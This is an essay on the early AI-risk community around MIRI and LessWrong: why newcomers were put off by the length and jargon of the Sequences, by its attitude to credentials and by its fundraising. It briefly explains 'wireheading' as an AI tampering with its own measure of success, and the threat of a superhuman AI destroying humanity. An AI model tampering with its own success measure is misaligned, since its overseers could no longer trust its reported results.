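# Why some newcomers were put off the early AI risk community

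## The groups, websites and texts a newcomer met

Between 2000 and 2013, people who feared that artificial intelligence (AI) might become dangerous gathered mostly around a small American nonprofit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and a few websites close to it. "Singularity" was the futurists' word for the moment when machines overtake human intelligence and the future becomes hard to predict. The institute's writers thought this might happen within the century and might well end the human species. Some readers went on to give money or work on the problem. Others liked the writing or shared the fear but still kept their distance. Their reasons concerned the community as much as its argument: how much it expected people to read, how it treated academic credentials, what its members said about their own abilities, how bluntly they argued, and how freely they talked about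 extinction.

### The claim about AI

The community's central claim was that a machine far more intelligent than any human might exist by the end of this century, and that it would probably destroy humanity unless its designers chose its goals very carefully.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder and main writer, begins the case on his home page by saying that humans have been the smartest minds around since the species arose, and that on a historical scale this is about to change. A machine better than people at designing machines could then improve itself, and each improvement could make the next one easier to find. This process would not by itself give the machine human values. A very capable program with a goal that took no account of people would have a use for the matter and energy they live on, and no reason to spare any of it. The community calls a risk of human extinction,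 or of some permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, an existential risk, and this one seemed the most pressing to Yudkowsky's circle.

Yudkowsky called the remedy Friendly AI, meaning a superhuman AI whose goals are compatible with human values. Members shortened this to FAI and called the unfriendly kind UFAI. When Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed the institute's staff, they described their mission as making sure that FAI came before UFAI. According to the notes Karnofsky (2011) published, a main research question was how to build an AI that can keep rewriting its own source code while holding one overall goal constant. The staff also hoped to assemble a team and build an FAI themselves one day, at a cost of perhaps several million dollars a year, so a newcomer heard both the warning and a very ambitious plan from the same dozen or so people.

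People could take part without sharing the community's views. Robin Hanson, the economist who started the blog where Yudkowsky became known, debated him there for weeks in late 2008 over whether a single AI could race ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson thought it unlikely.

### From the founding to the new name

The community's first meeting place was SL4, a mailing list that carried its first email on 6 February 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It covered superhuman AI, existential risk and transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology. The letters stood for "Shock Level Four". Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, explained that shock levels should measure which future technologies no longer shock a person. Someone at level two could discuss exploring the galaxy "without turning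 a hair". The name thus put the list's members at the far end of a scale on which most outsiders ranked near the bottom. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, also told prospective visitors that the list usually preferred advanced topics to "rehashing the basics".

Yudkowsky, then twenty, founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. MIRI, as the institute is now called, says in its own history that the founders originally wanted to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Over the next three years, Yudkowsky came to think that such a machine would not automatically follow human morality, and the institute shifted most of its research to that problem. It kept its original name for another decade.

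The institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005. The investor Peter Thiel matched $100,000 of donations that winter, and in May 2006 the institute held the first Singularity Summit, a yearly public conference, at Stanford. That November, Hanson and Yudkowsky began writing on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about the ways human judgement goes wrong. Yudkowsky posted there at great length, and in February 2009 (early March, according to the EA Forum) he used those posts as the initial content for a new community site, LessWrong. Readers call the posts the Sequences because he grouped them in series to be read in order. The 2015 book version, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, has 333 of them. According to *History of Less Wrong*, by Deku-shrub, Worley and colleagues, the site was busiest between 2011 and 2013 and drew over 15,000 pageviews a day at its peak.

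On 30 January 2013 the institute took a deliberately bland new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It had just sold the Summit to Singularity University, an unrelated organisation, and its old name invited confusion with the buyer's. But MIRI (2013) also reported that, in its market research, researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". By then the institute had also handed its work on rationality to a separate body, the Center for Applied Rationality, to concentrate on research. The renaming is decent evidence that the institute thought its public image was hurting it, at least among researchers.

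Yudkowsky wrote most of what a newcomer read, but other people ran the institute and spoke for it. Michael Vassar was its president from 2009 to 2012. Luke Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011, became executive director that November, and gets much of the credit for making the institute more professional. Carl Shulman, a researcher, and his colleague Anna Salamon tried to get the institute's ideas into academic publications. Karnofsky, an outsider who could direct money, explained on LessWrong in May 2012 why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors.

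### Why the way in was a site about reasoning

LessWrong described itself as a community blog for refining human rationality, which might have surprised a person who came because they were worried about AI. For the site's first weeks, until the end of April 2009, Yudkowsky banned discussion of two subjects, the singularity and artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities). Members joked about "The Topics that Must Not be Named" and, as LessWrong's *Topic that must not be named* records, "The Institute that Must Not be Named".

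The explanation starts with the SL4 list, whose members Yudkowsky found unable to think in ways that seemed obvious to him. Deku-shrub and colleagues describe him trying to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for how far evidence should shift a belief, then giving up and going quiet. In April 2003 he told the list that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them with a book on the theory and practice of rationality, which is more or less what the Sequences became.

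He gave the reason openly in a 2009 post, *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*. He argued that some causes take "a little more rationality than usual" to appreciate, even for a sympathetic bystander, and that his own institute was an extreme case. After years of "bogging down", he had turned to creating rationalists first. He said that not all of them would take an interest in his own project, and that this was fine.

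The site was meant both to teach habits of thought that were useful to anybody and to find people for the institute, and he said so. Timelines quotes the institute's 2009 review, which called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" (SIAI being the institute's initials). The plan makes sense if the claim about AI is true and ordinary reasoning fails on it, but to someone who accepts neither premise, it can look like long preparation for believing something strange. It also put visitors who understood the claim and rejected it in an awkward position, since members could always assume they had not yet done the reading.

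### A newcomer's path around 2010

Newcomers often arrived through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction that Yudkowsky began publishing on 28 February 2010, in which a young Harry applies the scientific method to magic. In the comments of *Welcome to Less Wrong! (2010-2011)*, where new members introduced themselves, a chemistry student describes seeing the title on Facebook, reading the story and following the author's page to the site. A physicist who worked on graphene came the same way. A doctoral student in physics had read an interview with Yudkowsky by the mathematical physicist John Baez. Others followed a recommendation. Wei Dai, who ran a mailing list on the idea that all possible worlds exist, told its members in *everything-list and the Singularity* that he now spent most of his online discussion time at LessWrong.

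These introductions are cheerful, and they would be. People who read two posts and closed the tab did not stop to introduce themselves.

A visitor first found a post, usually full of links to older posts, which were full of links in turn. The chemistry student read for a couple of hours, could tell she had "barely scratched the surface", and was delighted. Other people were put off by the texts' length and private vocabulary, which every visitor encountered before talking to anyone. The site advised newcomers to start with the Sequences. LessWrong Wiki's *FAQ*, in a version from 2014 or later, says "It's a good idea" to read them before posting, and warns that a post repeating mistakes the Sequences had covered would probably earn downvotes and a link to the relevant part. It also acknowledges that reading several years of blog posts takes a long time, and suggests a core selection.

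Members disagreed about this. The opening post of *Attention Less Wrong We Need an FAQ*, a 2010 discussion, calls the site "extremely intimidating to newcomers". One commenter asked why a cognitive psychologist with something to teach about biases should first have to read about quantum physics or Yudkowsky's intellectual coming of age. Another recalled that the constant references to AI and FAI had been the most confusing thing on arrival, and was still puzzled by them. The ban on discussing AI had ended barely a year earlier, but a newcomer to a site about rationality could already find AI mentioned everywhere without knowing why.

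The next step was to write something. Every post and comment had buttons for voting it up or down, so a newcomer's first attempt received a public score from strangers. A member's karma was the running total of the votes they received. According to the LessWrong Wiki's FAQ, points on comments and on posts in the informal Discussion section counted once, while points on posts in Main, the section for finished essays, counted ten times. A member needed 20 karma to post in Main. Someone who had earned 25 points from comments, and whose first essay in Main then settled at minus three, would drop to minus five karma.

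The FAQ asks members not to vote only on whether they agree, and says that thoughtful dissent usually does well. It also says that most users consider religion a settled question, and tells anyone planning to argue for a god to do "lots of homework" first. In the replies and votes, newcomers met the blunt argument and unusual shared beliefs that later led to the charge that the community was a cult.

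Votes could also be favorable. The graphene physicist was surprised by how many upvotes followed a remark that the Sequences' treatment of quantum mechanics contained no technical flaw. Other members explained that they had learned their quantum mechanics from Yudkowsky, who had no degree, and badly wanted an expert to tell them whether they had absorbed any mistakes. Their wish for an expert's opinion was at odds with the community's reputation for disdaining credentials. Credentials became a more pressing question when a reader looked into who stood behind the claim about AI. In the 2011 discussion *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?*, a commenter defending the institute conceded that it had no PhDs on its staff and was not well integrated with academia.

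Some readers then went to a meetup, where, according to the FAQ, people usually sat around chatting but sometimes played board games or did structured exercises. A student near Portland, Oregon, wrote in an introduction in *Welcome to Less Wrong 2012* about reading the site for about a year without an account. The student registered because Portland had no meetup and starting one required karma. Many interested readers never went to one. In the 2024 essay *Rat Traps*, Han recalls finding LessWrong in 2015, enjoying the Sequences while sensing "something occultic" about them, and following several related blogs for years. Han never joined the site and never felt drawn to attend a meetup.

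The keenest newcomers could go on to the Singularity Institute itself. Salamon (2009), in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, wrote that fifteen LessWrong readers had spent the summer in a big house in Santa Clara working on projects to reduce existential risk, and that working with the group had felt like learning to think. A further invitation, *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010), urged readers not to be intimidated, and said in the same sentence that the institute contained "most of the smartest people I've ever met". Claims of exceptional ability could appear anywhere on LessWrong, but here the institute was using them to recruit.

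Newcomers also encountered talk of extinction. In the comments on *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, an eighteen-year-old who had left high school described slowly realizing, after many of the essays and videos had failed to make it sink in, that people at the institute treated existential risk as "a Real Problem". The commenter responded by asking which skills would be useful, but another person might have backed away.

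Most readers would never move into a house in Santa Clara, but the institute could ask them for money. It had done so since the SL4 days. In a 2002 message, *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, Yudkowsky invited readers to consider "humanity's continuing acceleration toward the Singularity" and then to help if they were able. By 2010 the appeals had become organised campaigns. That December two donors, Edwin Evans and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, offered to match gifts up to $125,000. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* offered readers the chance to "double your impact" through a matching fund of $115,000. These were large sums for an organisation that, by the rough figures its staff gave Karnofsky, spent about $500,000 a year and took in $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from Thiel. Several of the larger donors had first come across the institute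 through the fan fiction.

Before giving money, a donor has to judge whether this particular group could do something about the risk from AI. A reader can enjoy an essay on cognitive bias, or even accept that AI might kill everyone, without having a view on that. Karnofsky accepted much of the argument about AI but held back on whether the group could help.

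## The length and vocabulary of the founding texts

Yudkowsky's case that AI might kill everyone was enormously long and partly written in terms he had invented. Karnofsky enjoyed the Sequences and studied the institute's argument closely, but few people who heard the claim had time to study it that closely.

### Hundreds of thousands of words

In September 2000 Yudkowsky paused work on a paper about building a superhuman AI to write what he thought would be "a small subpaper" on making one friendly. By April the subpaper was 740 kilobytes, compared with 360 for the rest of the paper (Yudkowsky, 2001, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*). At about six characters a word, 740 kilobytes is some 120,000 words, the length of a fairly long novel.

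The finished version came out that June. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, called it a "near-book-length explanation" and recommended that anyone who needed to understand the subject well read it straight through. Shorter articles were available for people with less time. In the current edition, the references begin on page 278, after a glossary of more than forty pages. He thought readers might enjoy browsing the glossary "as a break from straight reading".

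The Sequences were several times longer. A LessWrong member used a program to count 917,854 words in 702 posts, excluding the threads of quotations. Someone on the institute's staff had asked for the figure to get a sense of "how ridiculous it is" to tell people to read the Sequences, and calculated that they were 1.16 times as long as the King James Bible. The staff member added that even Christians, who expect to live in paradise forever, seldom read the Bible from cover to cover.

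Other counts depend on what they include. Ciphergoth (2011), a LessWrong member, collected Yudkowsky's posts up to the end of 2010 in an e-book. One reader, puzzled to be only 70% of the way through after so long, counted 1,040,000 words and calculated that a paper copy with pages the size of a Kindle screen would be 62 centimetres thick. The same reader was enjoying it and told others not to be put off. The 2015 book, *Rationality*, is a selection, but at roughly 600,000 words it is still about as long as *War and Peace*.

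| Text | Words | Hours at 250 words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| *Creating Friendly AI*, draft of April 2001 | about 120,000, estimated from file size | 8 |
| The Sequences, as 702 posts | 917,854 | 61 |
| Yudkowsky's collected posts to the end of 2010 | 1,040,000 | 69 |
| *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, 2015 | about 600,000 | 40 |

At 250 words a minute, a million words takes about 67 hours to read. Someone who read for half an hour every evening would finish the book in 80 evenings and a million words in 133. But that speed is comfortable for easy prose, and some of these posts are about quantum mechanics or probability theory. At 150 words a minute, the book takes 67 hours and the million words 111, not counting the comments.

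Before 2015 it was also hard to know where to start. When Rob Bensinger announced *Rationality*, which he edited, he said that one of the most common complaints about the old Sequences was their lack of a standard order. They looked to him more like a "looping web" than a line. Readers who followed the links complained of ending up with too many open browser tabs. One member had a friend who loved Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story but refused to read the Sequences for fear of getting hooked, having heard that they were like TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling that is known for keeping people reading for hours.

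### Why Yudkowsky wrote at such length

In *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (October 2007), Yudkowsky set out a theory of why the case could not be short. Inferential distance is the number of steps of argument between what a listener already accepts and the speaker's claim. If you tell your neighbours that you have found an oasis, they need only one new fact, because they already know what an oasis is and why water is worth having. Yudkowsky thought that nearly all conversation was like this while humans were evolving, in bands of at most 200 people who shared almost all their background knowledge. He reasoned that anyone in such a band who said something with no obvious support was a liar or a fool.

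The conclusions of modern science may be a hundred steps from common knowledge, but Yudkowsky argued that people still expect one step to be enough. His example is a biologist who defends evolution to a physicist by calling it the simplest explanation. The physicist finds this convincing because he has absorbed several centuries of successful simple theories. To someone without that history, the remark is only mildly interesting and the biologist seems infatuated with an idea, while the biologist concludes that non-scientists are idiots.

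The evolutionary part of this is speculative, but the practical advice does not depend on it. Yudkowsky writes that if you start too far along, you are "just talking to yourself", so an argument has to begin from something the audience already accepts and supply every step after that.

Within weeks, this delayed one of his own posts, about people who believe they have found one simple goal that would make a superhuman AI safe. He had scheduled it for 31 October 2007, but in December he admitted in *Fake Fake Utility Functions* that he had been about to publish it "in 'just a few days' for the past month". (A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how desirable they are.) He kept noticing other things he had to explain first. "It's incredible how one little issue can require so much prerequisite material", he wrote, and he called the delay a demonstration of underestimated inferential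 distance.

That was one of many points in Yudkowsky's case about AI. Before "Value Theory", the book covers the mathematics of evolution and how words work, then includes two courses on the idea that everything is physical and one on quantum physics. Readers who already knew some of this could skip ahead, but he was writing for people who might be missing any of it.

A long argument can leave a reader doubtful even when each step seems likely. If a conclusion depends on ten steps, and a reader is 95% sure of each one given the steps before it, the reader should be only about 60% sure of the conclusion. At 90% a step, the figure falls to 35%. In 2010 a commenter raised this problem with Yudkowsky, asking whether every step was really certain enough to keep the combined probability close to one. A defender can answer that the case had more than one line of argument. Two independent arguments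 for the same conclusion, each with a 60% chance of being sound, give an 84% chance that at least one of them is. But a newcomer had to read a great deal of the text to find out which steps the conclusion really needed.

Inferential distance can also explain too much. A listener who is a dozen steps away from a claim will find it absurd whether it is true or an elaborate mistake, and can't tell which from the outside. Yudkowsky himself warned speakers in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* not to hint that they were a dozen steps ahead of the audience, because "They'll just think you're condescending." Members gave this hint when they told a doubter to go and read the Sequences.

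### "Read the Sequences"

In 2010 Alexander Kruel, a German reader who posted as XiXiDu, asked on LessWrong why anyone should believe what the institute claimed. He gave the institute money and was not hostile to it. He had no formal education, had worked as a baker and on road repairs, and had taught himself English. He could follow many of the site's arguments individually, but he could not judge how likely the whole structure was to be true, and he thought it might be what Germans call a castle in the air. He asked supporters to show him the evidence and probability estimates that had convinced them.

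One of Kruel's examples was the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of reality. He doubted that it could support further speculation. Yudkowsky told him to read the quantum physics sequence, where he would find the supposed castle in the air "nailed down with shocking solidity". He was busy preparing for the Singularity Summit, so he left other members to find the links. In a later comment, he said he first needed to know whether Kruel had done the reading and it had failed, or had not done the reading.

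Another supporter told Kruel that he seemed to want a brochure. Kruel replied that he already knew the arguments. He was asking for what an academic would want, because he had tried to interest academics in the site and they had skimmed it and found no references. He thought an organisation that asked for money to stop something from taking over the universe should write down its estimates where people could find them. Instead, the answer was always somewhere among thousands of posts and comments.

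In a later discussion he noted that members said nobody could judge the claim about AI without having read the Sequences, which take 40 to 70 hours. An outsider would want a reason to spend that time on them rather than on other long books. The best reason would be that the claim was probably true, or at least plausible, but outsiders supposedly couldn't judge that without reading the Sequences first. They could rely only on what members said about themselves. When Kruel sent people to the site, they skimmed a few posts and saw nothing new. He suspected that the people who could read the Sequences easily already knew most of what was in them, and that those who would learn the most lacked the education to follow them.

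Supporters could rightly say that 67 hours is very little time to spend if the survival of the species is at stake. But people could make the same argument for any text that contains a big enough promise or threat, as the staff member who compared the Sequences with the Bible had noticed.

A better answer is that people do not have to decide about all 67 hours at once. They can read one post, and if it is good they can read another. Many members came in this way, and by the time they reached the posts on AI they had good reason to think Yudkowsky worth reading. The member Kruel was arguing with similarly said that a fairly small amount of reading and practice would improve many people's judgement, and that nobody had to accept every claim on the site. This makes Kruel's difficulty a much weaker reason not to begin. The answer is less helpful to somebody who wants to know about AI in particular,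 because an excellent essay on overconfidence is weak evidence about what a superhuman machine would do.

Every advanced science poses the same problem. Hardly anybody can check general relativity for themselves, so outsiders rely on the many independent people who have done the work and agree, and on satellite navigation, which would drift if the theory were wrong. In 2010 the institute had nothing comparable to offer. Kruel did look for independent readers, including John Baez, the mathematical physicist who had interviewed Yudkowsky. He asked whether Baez would take the time to read the Sequences and the institute's papers if told that they would convince him that AI mattered much more than climate change. Baez answered that he had already read most of them and had been interested in the subject since about 1980. Kruel concluded that either the case was weak or a first-rate mathematician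 had failed to understand it. He missed a third possibility, that Baez understood the argument but weighed its uncertain parts differently. Still, Baez's answer counts against the idea that people doubted the case only because they had not done the reading.

"Read the Sequences" became a stock reply, and some people took it as an insult. David Gerard, a LessWrong member who also wrote for the sceptics' site RationalWiki, called it an extremely rude way to dismiss somebody, since it asked them to read a million words of philosophy before they could speak. Others thought this criticism unfair. One member, who had asked about personal identity in the site's chat room and been pointed to the relevant sequence, found it more useful than a hurried answer would have been, despite still disagreeing with it. Another said that nobody was really told to read the whole thing, and that the purpose was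 to spare members from explaining the basics again to each new arrival.

The disagreement is partly about what people said. Kruel got a long series of posts on quantum mechanics in reply to a question about AI. That falls somewhere between refusing to talk by pointing to the whole archive and courteously linking to the one post that answers the question.

People could belong to the community without reading everything. One member took part for months before sitting down to the Sequences. A critic who posted a long list of complaints in 2014 had read only some of the Sequences, despite having attended meetups and signed up for cryonics, the freezing of one's body after death in the hope of later revival. When *Rationality* came out, another member hoped it would be the excuse they needed to finally read the whole thing, after years of looking up single posts whenever they met an unfamiliar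 reference. An outsider who took the advice to read the Sequences literally may have been trying to read more than many members had.

### New names, some for old ideas

The vocabulary was an obstacle from the start. *Creating Friendly AI* lists "Shaper/Anchor Semantics", "Wisdom Tournaments", "Singularity-Safing" and "The Sysop Scenario" on its contents page. Even "Friendly" was a technical term. Yudkowsky explained that it referred only to behaviour that people would roughly call friendly, not to copying the human instinct for friendship. Readers who relied on the ordinary meaning would misunderstand the project.

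Some of the community's terms had close relatives in academic work. Psychologists and economists write about the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty informed people have in imagining not knowing something. Speakers who underestimate what Yudkowsky called "inferential distance", the gap between them and their listeners, are largely making this mistake. "Typical mind fallacy", the LessWrong name for assuming that other people's minds work like one's own, overlaps with what social psychologists call the false-consensus effect. A "subgoal stomp" in *Creating Friendly AI* is a failure in which a lesser goal overrides the goal it was meant to serve. Sociologists had long used the term "goal displacement" for the same failure in organisations, such as officials coming to care more about a form than about its purpose.

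Other terms named ideas that had no standard name. "Wireheading" came from science fiction, where people run a current through the pleasure centres of their own brains. In AI, it means a system tampering with its own measure of success. AI researchers had no settled name for this in 2001, though many now call it reward tampering. "Shaper/anchor semantics", part of Yudkowsky's scheme for letting an AI correct its programmers' moral mistakes, has no standard equivalent, and a reader could learn it only from him.

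A social psychologist who comes across "typical mind fallacy" in a post will know of decades of experiments on false consensus, and of a dispute over how far it is an error, since one's own habits are some evidence about other people's. Because the name is new, they have to read the post to find out that they know the subject, and then read it again to see whether anything in it is new. They may also suspect that the writer has never heard of the experiments. An untrained reader can guess from the name roughly what the mistake is and find a lively explanation one click away. But if they later search for the term, they will find mostly other people from the same websites.

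In 2014, a member proposed that the site's wiki translate its jargon into the proper philosophical terms. That would have taken little work and might have helped both kinds of reader.

Standard terms can be just as hard. Kruel tried to read a post on a statistical method for sorting data into groups, which its author had meant to be friendly, and gave up at the phrase "within-cluster sum of squared differences". Members discussed at some length whether anybody could fail to understand a sum of squared differences, and one of them told readers to "just parse the damn phrase". Kruel then explained that he had been unsure of the word "cluster". The members trying to help had gone back one step, but to the wrong one, as Yudkowsky's post on inferential distance predicts. Kruel asked for difficulty labels and links to the background rather than simpler posts, and said that hard posts made him want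 to learn more mathematics.

### Attempts to make the texts easier

By 2015 MIRI had accepted much of the complaint. Bensinger's *Announcement* (2015) promised new introductions to make the book more accessible, and a glossary of references and jargon that LessWrong members would help write. The essays now had a fixed order, and readers could go through them without following the links.

One longtime reader had hoped to buy copies of *Rationality* for other people but decided, on rereading it, that this would probably accomplish nothing. In the comments on the book, the reader pointed out that Yudkowsky's preface, largely a list of his own mistakes, would mean little to anyone who did not know him. The book introduced probability distributions about 15% of the way in without explaining them. One intended recipient was a relative about to start high school, who liked science and came from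 a very religious family. The book used religion as an example of error so often that the gift might have caused a rift.

Bensinger agreed about the jargon and the need for a better opening, but said the treatment of religion was so thoroughly built into the Sequences that removing it would mean writing another book. He accepted that the book would work less well for believers, as it would for people who dislike mathematics or philosophy. Another commenter observed that the Harry Potter story was already an accessible version.

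In the 2014 discussion, some members also questioned whether newcomers should start with the Sequences at all. The person who had written most of LessWrong's introductory pages suggested making the Sequences less prominent on the home page, the "about" page and the FAQ, but did not want to do so without a consensus. Another member wanted to send people to the original sources wherever there were any, to cut down on jargon, attract readers who already respected those sources, and make the site look less like a cult.

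A third member strongly disagreed, calling the Sequences "vastly more readable than the original sources", which this member had repeatedly tried, found boring and given up on. The member added that the originals had been available all along and no community had formed around them. This is a serious point in favour of Yudkowsky's way of writing. Plenty of people who would never have opened a textbook on probability read hundreds of pages of his essays for pleasure, some of them for months, so the length did not put everyone off. But the member's experience is weak evidence of how academics would react, since they were used to the originals, and the institute needed to persuade them too.

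In *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, written years after the institute changed its name, a moderator still told participants that they "are expected to have absorbed" the principles in the Sequences. The moderator admitted that the basics were poorly indexed and advised people to begin with the *Highlights*, a selection of 49 essays. *New User's Guide to LessWrong* presents the Sequences under a heading about the site's philosophical heritage.

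A shorter reading list does not remove the jargon from the rest of the site. In 2024 someone who had read LessWrong for years registered and wrote that the posts were still too full of jargon and self-reference for a generalist with ADHD. This reader reported that an article marked as an eight-minute read could take three hours to put into plain language, and that the result was often obvious. Another newcomer with ADHD felt the same about many of the posts, but not about the Sequences, where the odd terms seemed to stand for ideas that came up often enough to need a short name.

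## How the community treated degrees, journals and experts

Academic readers who weren't put off by the vocabulary often asked who Yudkowsky was to teach them their own subjects. Critics usually combined three objections: Yudkowsky had no degree, the institute published little in journals, and its best-known writers thought academic training was a poor guide to the truth. A reader could object to any one of these without minding the others, since self-taught people do publish in journals and plenty of professors think badly of universities. The low opinion of academic training probably gave the most offence, because these readers had been through that training themselves.

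### A founder with no degree

Yudkowsky did not attend high school or college, and he wrote openly about teaching himself. In a 2007 post he described a theory from his youth that required nerve cells to exploit quantum gravity. He had thought he was being properly scientific because neurologists would one day be able to test the theory, but he later called it by far the most embarrassing mistake of his life. He concluded that the ordinary rules of science had not been strict enough to stop him, and that respected scientists were making the same errors in respected journals. Another possible lesson is that a good supervisor would have quickly talked him out of the theory.

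In *Is That Your True Rejection?* (December 2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that people who rejected his views on superhuman AI often gave his lack of a PhD as the reason. He thought they had first rejected the idea because it reminded them of science fiction or a doomsday cult, and then looked for a reason. As evidence, he pointed out that people did not raise the objection when he wrote about human reasoning, where he had no PhD either. He also predicted that if he got one, the same people would tell him to come back when he had tenure at a major university.

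This is probably right about some people. But readers cannot check a prediction about a superhuman machine the way they can check a post on reasoning, so they have to judge the person making it. A doctorate at least shows that several specialists once examined that person's work. A commenter on the post said that a PhD, and what people with PhDs thought of his claims, "can certainly be relevant", and advised him to care much more about experts who could build on his work than about the average person.

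Two readers with experience of graduate school disagreed about whether it would have helped Yudkowsky. One, a doctoral student in computer vision, spent most days programming an interface for sociologists who were working with his adviser, and thought Yudkowsky was right to avoid graduate school. The other had lost three years to a doctorate that failed when the laboratory closed. This reader agreed that it would be pointless for Yudkowsky to enrol now, but argued that the training has a purpose, because grand ideas are not enough in a field with as few constraints as transhumanism. The student concluded instead that if the field offered so little to test ideas against, a list of peer-reviewed papers did not show whose ideas were better.

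The institute took a similar view of its own appointments. A LessWrong member asked whether it would look bad to have an executive director who had recently been an intern. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser, who had gone from first contact to the top job within nine months, replied that the institute was not a place where you needed to "pay your dues". He said it would put anyone to work where they could do the most good if they were competent, hard-working, easy to get along with, and clearly committed to rationality and to reducing existential risk. The institute did not require a PhD or care whether people came from Princeton or a community college.

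This rule let in able people whom a university would have turned away, but outsiders had to rely on the institute's judgement of who was able. A person who doubted the case about AI might have trouble showing the required commitment, so the rule could favour people who already agreed.

An older page, which Yudkowsky published in 2003 for people who wanted to program a "seed AI" (one that could improve itself), was harder to defend. He wrote, partly as a joke, that he was tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful", but would not hold anyone's "reckless youth" against them. *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017), a blog post by someone who had been talking to machine-learning researchers, describes one who said the page was clearly the work of a crank. This researcher thought badly of everything connected with Yudkowsky, including effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how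 to do the most good. The blogger had at first taken the page for a parody.

When the blogger asked about the page, Yudkowsky skimmed it and said he saw it roughly as a scientist sees an old paper that the field has moved past, which stopped short of a retraction. Many of the researchers the blogger spoke to had not heard that anyone was working on the risk, so the page can't have put off very many of them. But fourteen years after he wrote it, the page was still losing him goodwill in the field he most needed to persuade.

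Other outsiders liked the self-taught manner. In the introduction to his 2016 Scientific American interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the journalist John Horgan found "the arrogance of the autodidact" in Yudkowsky's writing and thought it was part of his charm.

### Why the institute wrote for blogs

Muehlhauser argued both sides of the question about journals within about two months. In March 2011, before he became an intern, he posted instructions for getting the institute's work into mainstream cognitive science journals. He thought publishing there would impress some donors and make the institute look more credible. He also thought short papers with references would save it from answering the same questions repeatedly, and might help other researchers understand the problems and work on them.

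In April Muehlhauser moved to the Bay Area, talked to the institute's staff and wrote a second post, giving the reasons against publishing in journals. He wrote that more people read Yudkowsky's blog, or the drafts on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's website, than read the journals. Reviewers disliked anything that sounded weird, and much of the work came after a paper was accepted, when adjusting its sentences took dozens of hours. Publication took between four months and two years. Academics who want tenure have to accept all this, he argued, but the institute was trying to solve hard problems quickly.

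His model was the Polymath Project of 2009, in which the Cambridge mathematician Tim Gowers put an unsolved problem on his blog and invited anyone to help. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote 800 mathematical comments, and by the end Gowers was confident that they had solved the problem. Muehlhauser said that LessWrong members had made progress on decision theory, the study of how to choose well, in much the same way. But two of the Polymath contributors had won the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, so other mathematicians had good reason to take the blog seriously. The group also published its proof in a leading journal.

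The delay matters less because a writer can put a paper online the day it goes to a journal. The hours of revision were a real burden for such a small organisation. But reviewers find mistakes and make an author explain the idea to outsiders, which Yudkowsky's work on decision theory badly needed. He had written more than a hundred pages on "timeless decision theory", a proposal for how to choose when others can predict your choice. In the comments on a 2011 post by Muehlhauser, *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline*, a professional philosopher reported sending the paper to five of the world's leading decision theorists, and said those who replied had clearly not grasped the main idea. Given their expertise, the philosopher blamed the paper. The philosopher was sympathetic to LessWrong, thought it healthy for its members to ignore most academic philosophy, and wanted academics to benefit from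 the members' own philosophy.

Muehlhauser agreed that the ideas needed writing up. The member who had asked about the institute's lack of rigour hoped that within 15 years he or she could shelve a textbook on the mathematics of Friendly AI beside the standard works on causality and computation. Muehlhauser said he would love to see one, provided that it did not explain how to build anything dangerous. He estimated that 30 to 40 papers were "just waiting to be written", because the conceptual work was done and only writers were lacking. Many academics would doubt this, because they have discovered gaps in their own ideas while writing papers.

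After 2011 the institute wrote up more of its research as academic papers. In 2014 a workshop at AAAI, a major AI conference, accepted a paper on when programs that can read each other's code will cooperate, and a smaller conference accepted one on machines that improve themselves.

### The argument that training is not enough

Yudkowsky explained his doubts about ordinary science in several posts in May 2008, alongside his series on quantum physics. He described science as a set of rules for people who cannot trust their own judgement. Under those rules, scientists have to run the experiment and let others check it, however sure they feel. He thought the rules worked, but slowly, and that they helped little when two theories predicted the same results or when the experiment would come too late. His main example was the many-worlds interpretation, which he thought physicists should have accepted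 decades earlier because the usual alternative adds a process for which there is no separate evidence.

He thought people could use probability theory to judge how strongly to believe a theory before anyone tested it, and that scientists mostly did not learn this in their training. They learned the habits of their own laboratory and could reason as badly as anyone else outside it. He wanted people to keep doing experiments but also to hold themselves to a stricter standard.

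The institute feared an intelligence explosion, in which an AI would rapidly improve itself. Muehlhauser said, "We can't try an intelligence explosion and see how it turns out." People would have to predict it correctly without experiments, so they would need to reason unusually well.

If scientists are right to distrust private reasoning, someone who has only private reasoning should be less confident, however urgent the question is. Many-worlds was a poor example for showing that the stricter standard works, because physicists still disagree about it, so nobody can say that Yudkowsky got to the right answer first.

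Muehlhauser knew philosophy well when he criticized it in *A Diseased Discipline* in 2011. He wrote a philosophy blog, had spent thousands of hours reading the literature, and had just published a list of useful work by academic philosophers, which LessWrong members voted up heavily. He complained that philosophers rely on intuition without asking how the brain produces it, and that the scientifically minded ones waste their effort persuading colleagues that people are made of atoms. He also thought the profession spends too long reinterpreting dead philosophers, and that too few of its members learn cognitive science or AI, where confused ideas are soon exposed because nobody can write them as programs. He advised readers with a philosophical problem to study mathematics and science, and to ask a fellow rationalist which philosophers were worth reading.

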